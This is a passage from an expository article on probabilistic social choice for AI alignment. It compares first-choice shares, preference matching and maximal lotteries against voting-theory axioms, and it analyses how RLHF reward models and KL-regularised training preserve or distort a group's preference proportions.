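With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ranking y1, y2, y3 has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which matches the 84 of 280 voters who have that ranking. The probability that y comes first is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The probability that y comes above y' is w(y) / (w(y) + w(y')), because this is the probability that y takes the first position that goes to either of them. The normalised weights are therefore both the first-choice shares and the matching lottery. Of the 280 voters, 140 rank y1 first, 84 rank y2 first and 56 rank y3 first, which gives (0.5, 0.3,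 0.2).

A perfect Bradley–Terry fit does not guarantee this agreement. Suppose 21 of the 280 voters change from y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 to y2 ≻ y1 ≻ y3, and another 21 change from y3 ≻ y2 ≻ y1 to y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2. The first group now prefers y2 to y1 and the second now prefers y1 to y2, so every pairwise share stays the same. The matching lottery is still (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but the first-choice shares are now (0.425, 0.375, 0.2). Pairwise shares alone therefore cannot determine first-choice shares, however many comparisons a developer collects.

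Xiao and colleagues also compare their formula with a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, in which each voter belongs to one of several hidden types and each type has its own weights. The average over types looks just like group preference matching, but Xiao and colleagues stress that their lottery is meant to directly summarise the preferences people expressed, whereas a mixture model infers hidden types from the data.

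The mixture would nevertheless supply the condition missing for the uniqueness theorem, which is that the rankings within each subgroup follow a Plackett–Luce model. Each subgroup's matching lottery then equals its first-choice shares, so the weighted average equals the whole group's first-choice shares under any division into such subgroups. A good fit to the pairwise shares does not guarantee that the condition holds.

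### An older idea: averaging individual probabilities

Economists had proposed averaging people's choice probabilities half a century earlier. In 1973 Michael Intriligator published a probabilistic model of social choice in which each person i has a probability q_i(y) of choosing y. With m voters, his average rule is

p(y) = (q_1(y) + … + q_m(y)) / m.

*Social preference ordering in a probabilistic voting model* (1975) describes the process in two stages. Society first averages the individual probabilities, then chooses an alternative at random using the averaged probabilities. If each voter is certain to choose a particular response, the averages are the first-choice shares. The first-choice reading of group preference matching is therefore a special case of Intriligator's rule.

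Intriligator showed that his rule is the only one with three properties:

- The rule returns a lottery for every combination of individual lotteries.
- A response that has probability 0 for every voter has probability 0 for the group.
- When a voter's probability for a response rises, the group's probability for it also rises, at the same rate whichever voter it is.

With at least three responses, the reasoning is short. By the third property, the group's probability for a response depends only on the sum of the voters' probabilities for it. Let g be the function that turns this sum into the group's probability. The second property gives g(0) = 0. Now suppose three responses have the sums s, t and m − s − t, and the voters shift everything from the second response to the first. The third response keeps its probability and the lottery still has to add up to one, so g(s) + g(t) = g(s + t).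 An increasing function with this property is a straight line through zero. Since g(m) = 1, its slope is 1/m, which is the average rule. (A similar shift shows that g is the same for all responses.)

Preference matching violates Intriligator's second property. Neither of the two opposed voters would choose y2 from the full list, but the matching lottery gives it a probability of 1/3. Someone who finds that result attractive has a reason to reject the property, at least when voters also have second choices.

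Intriligator's approach was unusual at the time. Regenwetter (2002) observes that much of the work on social choice had assumed deterministic preferences, and lists Intriligator's model and Peter Fishburn's 1975 comment on it among the notable exceptions. In the mid-1980s, Prasanta Pattanaik used the example of three people, where two prefer x and one prefers y. A probabilistic model doesn't force society to choose x alone or y alone, but it does require plausible axioms to determine the probabilities.

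Even with only two candidates, basic fairness conditions do not determine a single voting rule. In *Towards a Theory of Elections with Probabilistic Preferences*, Fishburn and Gehrlein (1977) analyse two-candidate elections in which each voter has an unobservable probability of voting for each candidate. They consider rules that treat voters and candidates symmetrically and never penalise a candidate for gaining votes. For n voters, every such rule is a mixture of about n/2 basic rules, which range from a coin flip to simple majority.

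With three voters, the basic rules are a coin flip, a coin flip unless the vote is unanimous, and simple majority. When the vote is two to one, these rules give the leading candidate probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Using the second rule two thirds of the time and the majority rule one third of the time gives that candidate a probability of 2/3, which matches their share of the vote. Proportionality is therefore one option among many and needs its own argument.

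Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) make one such argument in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*. They consider individuals who may choose at random from any menu of options, and a planner who chooses on society's behalf. They require the planner to respect unanimous agreement about choice probabilities. For instance, if everyone chooses x at least twice as often as y, the planner must too. They prove that the planner meets this requirement for all menus exactly when the planner's choice probabilities are a weighted average of the individuals' probabilities, with the same weights for every menu.

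The theorem doesn't require equal weights. A planner who always copies one person satisfies its conditions, so weighting groups by size, as group preference matching does, needs the separate assumption that every voter counts the same.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey argue for averaging people's choices rather than their utilities, because an average of utilities depends on how each population's utilities are scaled, and nobody can infer the right scale from choice data. Suppose 90 percent of one population prefer a to b, and 30 percent of a second population of equal size do. Averaging their choices means choosing a with a probability of 60 percent, whatever the scale. A planner who instead maximises average utility always chooses a if each preference counts as one unit, but always chooses b if the second population's preferences count three times as much. The drawback of averaging choices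 is that people who care a great deal have no more influence than people who hardly care.

Statisticians use the same formula, called linear opinion pooling, to combine experts' probabilities for an uncertain event. They can weight each expert by reliability and later compare the pooled forecasts with what happened. A lottery over responses about banning cars has no comparable outcome to check it against.

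### If voters gave probabilities instead of rankings

Developers could ask each voter for a lottery and average the answers. The group's lottery would then trivially exist and be unique. Developers would not need an approximation with ε, and the division into subgroups would make no difference, because each subgroup's lottery would be the average of its members' lotteries by definition.

Voters could also express support for a compromise. Suppose each of the five voters gives 0.6 to their first choice, 0.3 to their second and 0.1 to their third. The average is (0.34, 0.36, 0.30), so y2 becomes the most probable response, although only one voter ranks it first. If voters with the same rankings each put all the probability on their favourite, the average would equal the first-choice shares. The result therefore depends heavily on how voters use the scale.

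So the wording of the request matters. A voter who answers 0.6 could mean "I would choose this response six times out of ten", "I am 60 percent sure that this response is the best one" or "the model should give this response to 60 percent of users". Intriligator's model uses the first meaning and opinion pooling uses the second. The third is a preference about the lottery, which can differ sharply from a ranking of the responses. For example, someone who favours the ban may still want the model to present both sides to everyone.

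Under the third meaning, voters also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three people want y1 to have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. If all three report honestly, the average is 0.4, but the first person can report 0 and lower it to the 0.3 they want.

Giving each voter probabilities does not remove the conflict with preference matching either. Suppose one voter has the lottery (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) over y1, y2 and y3, another has (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), and each keeps the same odds when choosing between only two responses. The first voter then chooses y1 over y2 with probability 0.78 and the second with probability 0.33, so the group's share for y1 over y2 is 5/9. By symmetry, the share for y3 over y2 is also 5/9, and y1 and y3 split evenly. These shares pass the odds test, but the matching lottery is (0.36, 0.29, 0.36), while the average of the two voters' lotteries is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

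## How does the requirement fit with the axioms of voting theory?

When every voter forms a separate subgroup, group preference matching gives the same lottery as random dictatorship. For the five voters with views on cars in the city centre, that lottery is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). A language model can follow random dictatorship without drawing ballots if its probabilities equal the first-choice shares.

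### Honest ballots and Gibbard's theorem

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking. If the rule outputs a lottery over responses, "gain" needs a definition. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives each voter a utility for every response and compares lotteries by expected utility. An honest ballot must then give the voter at least as much expected utility as any other ballot, whatever the other voters submit and whatever utilities fit the voter's true ranking.

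Random dictatorship meets this standard. Each of the five voters controls 0.2 of the probability and can put it on any one response, while the other four ballots determine the remaining 0.8. A voter always does best by putting their 0.2 on their favourite. If an opponent of the ban who fears y1 ranked the balanced answer y2 first, the lottery would change from (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The probability of y1 would stay the same, and the voter would only have moved 0.2 from their favourite, y3, to y2. The lower places on the ballot have no effect, so voters have no reason to lie about them either.

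Gibbard's paper also shows that hardly any other rule has this property. Suppose that

- voters submit strict rankings, without ties,
- there are at least three responses,
- the rule is strategyproof, and
- the rule is ex post efficient, which means that a response has probability 0 whenever every voter prefers some particular other response to it.

Then the rule is a random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed probability of being the one who decides. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein.

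The proof starts from the more general theorem that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of unilateral and duple rules. A unilateral rule depends on only one voter's ballot, and a duple rule chooses between only two fixed responses. Efficiency excludes the duple rules, because everyone might prefer a third response to both. It also requires each unilateral rule to return its voter's favourite.

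The same argument works with a weaker condition, unanimity, which requires that a response every voter ranks first be chosen with probability 1. A duple rule for y1 and y2 violates unanimity when everyone ranks y3 first. A unilateral rule ignores all ballots except the deciding voter's, so its output is the same as if everyone had submitted that ballot. To satisfy unanimity, it must therefore return the deciding voter's first choice.

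The theorem does not specify each voter's probability of being selected, so even a rule that always follows the same person satisfies every condition. Anonymity requires equal treatment of voters, which gives each of n voters the probability 1/n. Selecting each response with probability equal to its share of first choices is therefore the only anonymous lottery rule that is strategyproof and efficient for strict rankings of three or more responses.

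With two responses the theorem doesn't apply, and simple majority rule is strategyproof too. The restriction to strict rankings also matters, since a labeller could easily be indifferent between two paraphrases. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) describes the best-known extension to ties, random serial dictatorship. This rule puts the voters in random order, and each in turn narrows the list to their favourites among the remaining responses. It is still strategyproof and ex post efficient, but *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) notes that it fails a stronger efficiency condition, which random dictatorship satisfies when there are no ties.

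Gibbard regarded the result as bad news. He introduced random dictatorship as an "unattractive" example and called mixtures of this kind "grossly defective" ways to make community decisions. Brandl and colleagues see the theorem as much more positive than its counterpart for rules without chance, which permits only a true dictatorship. Gibbard's objection is weaker for a language model, because it makes a new random draw for each user and so gives every voter's favourite its share of the answers.

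No random dictatorship satisfies preference matching. With the two voters who have opposite rankings, preference matching requires a positive probability for y2, but a random dictatorship gives y2 zero probability because neither voter ranks it first. By the theorem, any rule that satisfies both preference matching and unanimity must therefore have some profile in which a voter can gain by casting a false ballot.

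Relaxing the conditions slightly allows few alternatives to random dictatorship. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* lets a rule give a small probability to a response that everyone finds worse than the same other response. With three responses and a limit of 1/6 on that probability, every strategyproof rule must still behave like a random dictatorship at least half of the time. Another option is to require strategyproofness only for voters with certain utilities. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) shows that if these include voters who are nearly indifferent between their two best options, no efficient rule that meets the requirement can be much more decisive than random dictatorship.

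First-choice shares can fail a stricter test called ex ante efficiency, which requires that there be no other lottery that every voter prefers. Suppose each of the five voters values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, and the four who disagree about the ban value the compromise, y2, at v. Under (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), each of these four expects 0.4 + 0.2v, so they would all prefer y2 with certainty if v is above 0.5. The fifth voter, who ranks y2 first, would prefer it too. Gibbard proved that, within his framework, when there are at least three options, any strategyproof rule that is always ex ante efficient must make one fixed person the dictator.

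Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply random dictatorship to AI training. They consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two actions, where each person's utility is a weighted sum of the actions' features. They prove that random dictatorship is strategyproof and unanimous in this setting. They also prove that a single model can give every participant the same expected welfare, exactly or as closely as desired, as drawing a person at random and deploying that person's ideal model. Only expected welfare has to match, so the single model's probabilities on individual questions may differ from those of the random draw. The result also assumes that the chosen features capture what people care about.

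### Equal treatment and merged electorates

First-choice shares satisfy anonymity because they depend only on how many voters rank each response first. They satisfy neutrality because relabelling the responses on every ballot relabels the counts in the same way. They are ex post efficient because a response that everyone ranks below some other response can't be anyone's first choice.

Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters each produce the same lottery, their union produces it too. First-choice shares satisfy this condition because the combined group's shares are a weighted average of the two groups' shares, and averaging two identical lotteries gives the same lottery.

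Matching lotteries also pass, although they are not always averages. If the same lottery p matches both groups, each group has the pairwise share p(y) / (p(y) + p(y')) for every pair, so their union has the same shares and the same matching lottery. The problem with subgroups in the previous section arose only when their lotteries differed.

### Duplicated responses

Suppose a developer adds y1', a second wording of the argument for the ban. The two wordings are clones if nobody ranks another response between them. Cloning-consistency requires that adding clones of one response leave the probabilities of all the other responses unchanged.

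Halpern and colleagues explain that this matters for language models because the same answer can appear in many paraphrases, and the number of paraphrases in a set of candidates often depends on how the developer sampled them. Exact copies are easy to merge, but slightly different versions are harder to find.

Consider four voters who split evenly between y1 and y2, and then add the clone y1':

- y1 ≻ y1' ≻ y2
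- y1' ≻ y1 ≻ y2
- y2 ≻ y1 ≻ y1'
- y2 ≻ y1' ≻ y1

The first-choice shares are 1/4 for each wording of y1 and 1/2 for y2, so the argument for the ban keeps the total probability of 1/2 it had before the addition. Cloning-consistency holds in general, because a voter whose favourite was y1 now ranks one of its clones first, and nobody else's favourite changes.

Preference matching violates the condition. People are evenly split on all three comparisons, so the matching lottery gives each response a probability of 1/3. The probability of an argument for the ban rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although nobody has changed their mind. With ten equally popular wordings of that argument, it would be 10/11. This is a serious drawback for a system that can rephrase any answer indefinitely.

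Real paraphrases may not be perfect clones, since some voters could rank another response between the friendly and blunt versions of the same answer. In that case, the guarantee for first-choice shares no longer applies exactly.

A stricter condition, composition-consistency, also requires clones to divide their joint probability in the proportions that the rule would give if voters compared only the clones. Suppose the two supporters of the ban prefer the wording y1 and the other three voters prefer y1'. On these two wordings alone, random dictatorship gives 0.4 to y1 and 0.6 to y1', so the ban's total of 0.4 should divide into 0.16 for y1 and 0.24 for y1'. But both supporters rank y1 first, so with all the options included, random dictatorship gives 0.4 to y1 and 0 to y1'.

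First-choice shares fail composition-consistency because only people who rank one of the clones first influence how the clones' combined share is divided. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since composition-consistency would let opponents and undecided voters help choose the wording of the case for the ban, which supporters could reasonably resent.

### Majorities

Majority consistency requires a rule that chooses a single winner to choose any response that more than half of the voters rank first. For a lottery, the axiom could mean that this response gets all the probability, or only that it gets more than any other response. A lottery that matches first-choice shares satisfies only the weaker reading. If 60 percent of voters rank y1 first, the lottery gives y1 a probability of 0.6, and no other response can get more than 0.4.

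Condorcet consistency extends the condition to every Condorcet winner, however few voters rank it first. First-choice shares fail Condorcet consistency on both readings. For the five voters, the Condorcet winner y2 gets probability 0.2, while y1 and y3 get 0.4 each. With a fourth response, the Condorcet winner can even get probability 0. This happens when three voters have three different favourites but the same second choice, which beats each favourite by two votes to one.

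The matching lottery does better whenever it exists. If more than half of the voters prefer y to y', then p(y) is greater than p(y'), so the probabilities follow the majority order. A Condorcet winner therefore has the highest probability, though it is less than 1. For the 280 voters above, y1 beats both alternatives and has probability 0.5.

First-choice shares fail partly because strategyproofness limits what any rule can achieve. *Relaxed Notions* proves that with m responses and at least three voters, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability of more than 2/m. The rule that reaches this limit draws two responses at random and returns the one the majority prefers. For the five voters, it gives (0.33, 0.67, 0). But if all five ranked y1 first, it would still return another response a third of the time, because the draw would leave out y1. With 100 responses, the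 rule guarantees a Condorcet winner a probability of only 2 percent.

### Independence and Arrow's theorem

Deleting a response tests another group of axioms, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the developer blocks y3, y2 becomes the first choice of the two opponents of the ban, so the first-choice shares change from (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6).

On one reading, independence means that removing some responses doesn't change the odds between the remaining ones, as in Luce's choice axiom. First-choice shares violate this condition, because the odds of y1 over y2 fall from 2 to 2/3. Matching lotteries satisfy it whenever they exist.

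On another reading, independence requires only that the lottery over the available responses depend on nothing but how voters rank those responses. First-choice shares satisfy this, because y3's position on the ballots makes no difference once y3 is unavailable. They also satisfy regularity, meaning that adding a response never raises the probability of an existing one. In the example, restoring y3 leaves y1 at 0.4 and lowers y2 from 0.6 to 0.2.

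*Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules* (Peleg and Pattanaik, 1986) shows that this version of independence, together with ex post efficiency and regularity, leads almost completely to weighted random dictatorship. Sprumont (2025) credits McLennan (1980) with a similar result, that a probabilistic version of independence and unanimity essentially characterise the random dictatorships. These results give a second way to derive first-choice shares, which does not depend on concern about dishonest voters.

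The original independence axiom comes from Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem. Arrow considered rules that turn voters' rankings into a collective ranking. He required that the collective order of any two options depend only on how voters rank those two, and that it follow any preference all voters share. With at least three options and no restrictions on voters' rankings, only dictatorships satisfy both conditions.

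The theorem doesn't directly apply to a lottery, because a lottery is not a ranking. The probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 describe how often a model produces each response, and they don't imply that the group judges y1 better than y2. If we read the probabilities as a ranking, with more probable responses placed higher, we run into Arrow's problem again, because the five voters would collectively rank y1 above y2, but deleting y3 would reverse that order.

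Lotteries don't remove the impossibility by themselves, either. According to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017), it persists for four or more options if preferences over lotteries follow expected-utility theory. Brandl and Brandt avoid it by no longer requiring collective preferences to be transitive, so the group may prefer lottery p to q, q to r and r to p.

In their model, individuals prefer whichever lottery is more likely to return the response they like better. The group prefers lottery p to lottery q if a randomly chosen voter is more likely to prefer a response drawn from p to one drawn from q than the reverse. Brandl and Brandt prove that this is the only way to satisfy Arrow's conditions on lotteries while treating voters equally. Even when the collective preferences form cycles, there is always a lottery that the group likes at least as much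 as any other.

### Maximal lotteries

These unbeaten lotteries are the maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in more detail in 1984. Their definition starts from the majority margin between two responses:

M(y, y') = P(y ≻ y') − P(y' ≻ y).

Imagine a game in which two players each name a response, and the player with the more popular response receives the majority margin from the other. A player can also choose at random according to a lottery. A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in this game, because it never loses on average, whatever the opponent does:

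sum of p(y) × M(y, y') over all y ≥ 0, for every response y'.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists. With strict rankings and an odd number of voters, there is exactly one.

For the five voters, y2 has a margin of 0.2 over each of the others, so a player who always names y2 never loses, and the maximal lottery is (0, 1, 0). Against the first-choice lottery (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), that player gains 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16 per round. In the Condorcet cycle, each response loses to another, so the optimal strategy is to choose each with probability 1/3, as in rock-paper-scissors.

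Maximal lotteries give all the probability to a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that most real political elections have one. In one simulation with 15 voters, the proportion of profiles with a Condorcet winner fell from 98 percent with three alternatives to 59 percent with fifty. When maximal lotteries randomise, they tend to concentrate on a few alternatives. On average they used fewer than four, out of up to 30.

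Brandl and colleagues prove in their main theorem that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Random dictatorship satisfies only the first. An alternative version of the theorem replaces composition-consistency with the weaker cloning-consistency and adds Condorcet consistency, which is the only axiom in that version that random dictatorship fails.

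The original proof describes an electorate only by the fractions of voters who hold each ranking. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extend the theorem to finite numbers of voters. They add mild background conditions, such as that copying every ballot the same number of times changes nothing. The theorem needs an infinite supply of possible alternatives. With a finite supply of five or more, some rules satisfy both consistency axioms but occasionally return lotteries that are not maximal. A language model with a maximum response length has a finite, though enormous, supply. Brandl and Brandt report that the result then holds approximately in one direction, in that any rule satisfying both axioms returns lotteries that are close to maximal.

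The following table compares the two rules for strict rankings.

| Condition | First-choice shares | Maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity, neutrality, ex post efficiency | Yes | Yes |
| Strategyproofness | Yes | No |
| Population-consistency | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning-consistency | Yes | Yes |
| Composition-consistency | No | Yes |
| A majority's favourite gets all the probability | No | Yes |
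| A majority's favourite gets the highest probability | Yes | Yes |
| A Condorcet winner gets all the probability | No | Yes |
| A Condorcet winner gets the highest probability | No | Yes |
| Adding a response never raises another's probability | Yes | No |
| With two responses, probabilities equal pairwise shares | Yes | No |

The example of the five voters shows why maximal lotteries are not strategyproof. Suppose one supporter of the ban falsely reports y1 ≻ y3 ≻ y2. The reported preferences then favour y3 over y2 by three to two, which completes a cycle, and the maximal lottery changes from choosing y2 with certainty to choosing each option with probability 1/3. The supporter gains if they value y2 at less than halfway between y1 and y3.

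The Condorcet cycle also shows how adding a response can raise the probability of an existing one. Without y3, y1 beats y2 by two votes to one and gets all the probability. Adding y3 raises y2 from 0 to 1/3, because y2 beats y3.

The last row of the table matters most for reproducing a group's preferences. When 51 percent of voters prefer y1 and 49 percent prefer y2, the maximal lottery always produces y1, which preference matching rules out. Accepting the axioms that characterise maximal lotteries therefore means giving up proportionality even when there are only two options.

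Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept this consequence and recommend replacing RLHF with maximal lotteries. They think a model should return what the majority prefers and vary its answers only when there is no clear winner. They also prove that Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains directly on pairwise preferences, approximates these lotteries.

### Proportional shares of a budget

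Brandl and colleagues point out that probabilities can also stand for shares of money or time. Suppose n voters each approve one or more options, and each voter benefits from whatever share of a budget goes to the options they approve. Proportionality can then take several forms.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Individual fair share | The options that a voter approves get at least 1/n in total. |
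| Unanimous fair share | If k voters approve exactly the same options, those options get at least k/n in total. |
| Group fair share | For any k voters, the options that at least one of them approves get at least k/n in total. |
| Proportionality for single-minded voters | If every voter approves exactly one option, each option's share equals the fraction of voters who approve it. |

Group fair share is the strongest of these conditions. It implies unanimous fair share, because voters with identical approvals are one kind of group. Unanimous fair share implies individual fair share, because a single voter is a group of one.

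Unanimous fair share also implies proportionality for single-minded voters. Each option must get at least as large a share of the budget as the fraction of voters who approve it, and since these fractions add up to one, no option can get more. Individual fair share does not imply this. If 99 voters approve only one option and one voter approves only another, it guarantees each option just 1 percent, so the single voter's option could get 99 percent.

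First-choice shares satisfy all four conditions, provided that voters approve their favourites. Each member of a group of k voters contributes 1/n to an option they approve, so the options approved by the group's members receive at least k/n in total. For single-minded voters, preference matching gives the same result as first-choice shares if each comparison between two options leaves out voters who are indifferent between them. The odds between two options are then the ratio of their numbers of supporters, which is also the ratio of their first-choice shares.

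Maximal lotteries fail even individual fair share, since an option gets all the probability if a majority of voters support only that option. An example in Brandl and Brandt's 2017 paper shows a similar effect when 100 delegates fully rank four proposals for a national budget. Proposals A, B, C and D are the favourites of 25, 20, 45 and 10 delegates, and the majorities among A, B and C form a cycle. The maximal lottery gives the four proposals probabilities of 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 and 0, whereas first-choice shares would give D 0.1.

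The fair-share conditions are weaker forms of the demand behind first-choice shares. Population-proportional alignment, a requirement proposed for language models, belongs to the same family. The fair-share conditions guarantee each group a minimum benefit without specifying which approved option provides it. If each of the five voters approves only their favourite, proportionality for single-minded voters requires the lottery (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). If the four who disagree about the ban also approve the balanced answer, y2, that lottery still satisfies every fair-share condition, but so does producing y2 every time.

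## Does training on a reward model meet the requirement?

RLHF can lose a group's proportions when developers fit the reward model or when they train the language model on its scores. To look at the reward model alone, suppose that the developers know what share of the group prefers each response in every pair, that all pairs count equally in the loss, and that each response can have any score. The softmax of the fitted scores is then the lottery to compare with the group's preferences.

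When the shares fit a Bradley–Terry model, this softmax is the matching lottery, so Xiao and colleagues conclude that reward modelling satisfies preference matching. The outcome is less obvious for the many groups that have no matching lottery.

### Reward models rank responses by Borda score

The Borda score of a response is the sum of its pairwise shares against all the others. With complete data, the logistic loss is

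L(r) = −(sum of P(y ≻ z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all ordered pairs y, z).

If the loss has a minimum at finite scores, its slope with respect to each score is zero there. Each opponent z contributes σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z) to the slope for r(y). Setting the sum of these contributions to zero gives the first-order condition

sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z ≠ y = sum of P(y ≻ z) over z ≠ y = Borda score of y.

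The predicted shares of each response therefore add up to the right total, although the individual predictions can be wrong.

It follows that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. At t = r(y), this sum includes the comparison of y with itself, which adds σ(0) = 1/2, so f(r(y)) is the Borda score of y plus 1/2. Because f is the same for every response and always increases with t, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. Halpern and colleagues trace the first-order condition to Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's.

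For the five voters with views on cars in the city centre, the Borda scores of y1, y2 and y3 are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The fitted rewards are about 0, 0.27 and −0.27. They predict that 57 percent of voters prefer y2 to y1 and 63 percent prefer y2 to y3, whereas both true shares are 60 percent. The softmax lottery gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of about 0.33, 0.43 and 0.25.

The first-choice shares of y1, y2 and y3 are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so the reward model makes y2, the response that the fewest voters rank first, the most probable. It also gives y1 and y3 different probabilities, although equally many voters rank them first. This is an example of Xiao and colleagues' proposition that reward modelling does not always return the group preference matching lottery.

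Dividing the voters into different subgroups would not help. The odds within a subgroup are ratios of head counts, so any average of matching lotteries has rational probabilities. The fitted odds t of y2 over y1 solve 4t³ − t² − t − 6 = 0, which has no rational solution.

A response that most voters rank first can also have a lower Borda score than another response. Suppose three voters have the ranking y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 and two have y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y1. The Borda score of y1 is 1.2 and that of y2 is 1.4. The softmax lottery gives the three responses probabilities of (0.38, 0.51, 0.11), while their first-choice shares are (0.6, 0.4, 0). y3 gets 11 percent although every voter ranks it below y2. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, and mention the classic complaint that this can reward blandness.

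The order of the rewards also depends on which responses the developers compare. If some responses appear in comparisons more often than others, the shares against them count for more. In the last example, y2 leads because every voter prefers it to y3. If y3 makes up less than a fifth of the responses sampled for comparison, y1 gets the higher reward, even though the voters' preferences are the same.

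### Labels that record only the majority's choice

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each comparison before fitting the reward model. Every pairwise share then becomes 1 or 0, so a response's Borda score becomes its Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by a majority.

Xiao and colleagues recommend this method, which they call Copeland RLHF, when several people label each comparison. A Condorcet winner then always gets the highest reward. If the majority preferences form a consistent order, the rewards follow that order.

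The method is much worse at preserving proportions. For the five voters, y2 beats both alternatives, so the first-order condition would require

σ(r(y2) − r(y1)) + σ(r(y2) − r(y3)) = 2.

But σ is always below 1, so no finite scores satisfy the condition. Widening the gaps between the scores always lowers the loss. With scores of 0, 1 and −1, the loss is 0.75 and the softmax gives y2 a probability of 0.67. With scores of 0, 5 and −5, the loss is 0.01 and the probability is 0.99. As the gaps widen, the lottery approaches (0, 1, 0), which is also the maximal lottery for this group.

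The same happens whenever there is a Condorcet winner. In practice, something such as a penalty on large scores or the end of training stops the scores from growing, so the minority's remaining share depends on that technical choice rather than on the minority's size. Even with only two responses and a 60 to 40 split, majority labels push all the probability towards the more popular response, which violates preference matching.

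Xiao and colleagues' proof sets the slope of the loss to zero, so it does not cover cases without a finite optimum. Their conclusion about the order still holds for a consistent majority, because the loss can approach zero only if the majority's choice leads in every comparison. When there is no optimum, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, accept any ranking that can result from scores whose loss is arbitrarily close to its lower limit.

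If only one person labels each pair, as Xiao and colleagues assume is normal, each recorded share is also 1 or 0 from the start, so ordinary reward modelling and Copeland RLHF are the same. Xiao and colleagues prove that RLHF is Condorcet consistent under this assumption and offer this as an explanation of its practical success. They also call this consistency "largely incidental", because it results from saving on labellers.

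The theorem concerns the winner among the recorded labels, which may not be the winner among the voters. Suppose one of the five voters labels each pair, drawn at random each time. The Condorcet winner, y2, wins both of its comparisons and so gets the highest reward with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. For y1 the probability is 0.24, and for y3 it is 0.16. With the remaining probability of 0.24, the labels form a cycle and all three rewards are equal.

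The resulting lotteries average (0.32, 0.44, 0.24) over many datasets, close to the softmax lottery from the complete profile. A reward model trained on many similar prompts might average over the labels in this way, but the theorem does not cover that case because it treats each prompt separately.

The two favourable results of Xiao and colleagues therefore require different data. Condorcet consistency needs one label per pair, or a majority vote, while preference matching needs shares such as 0.6, which a single label cannot record.

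### How the KL penalty distorts the proportions

Suppose now that the reward model is perfect. Policy optimisation can still change the proportions, because its objective combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model from the supervised step:

maximise (average of r(y) under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in this formula is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the training finds the best possible policy, the result is

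π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see this, call the right-hand side π̂(y). Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β × log(π̂(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π̂), which is largest when π equals π̂.

For two responses, the odds in the final model are therefore

odds of y1 over y2 = (odds under π_ref) × exp((r(y1) − r(y2))/β).

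If 60 percent of voters prefer y1, a perfect reward model scores it 0.405 higher than the other response, and exp(0.405) = 1.5, which equals the voters' odds of 60/40. The trained policy's odds match the voters' odds if β = 1 and the reference policy produces both responses equally often. The next table gives the trained policy's probability of y1 in other cases.

| Probability of y1 under the reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
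|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.9998 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.37 |

A small β magnifies the majority's lead because it raises the odds of 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. Xiao and colleagues point out that a small enough β keeps the response with the highest reward the most probable, but it also nearly eliminates all the others. For the five voters, a β of 0.1 and an even reference policy turn the softmax lottery (0.33, 0.43, 0.25) into (0.06, 0.93, 0.00).

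A skewed reference policy distorts the proportions even when β = 1. This can reduce the majority's share too. As the last row shows, if the reference policy almost never produces y1, the final model almost never does either. Xiao and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this bias preference collapse, and stress that it persists even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

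Very skewed reference policies appear to be common. Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt from language models based on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and computed the reference policy's probability of one response relative to the other. Most of the values were close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences on the same pairs were spread much more evenly.

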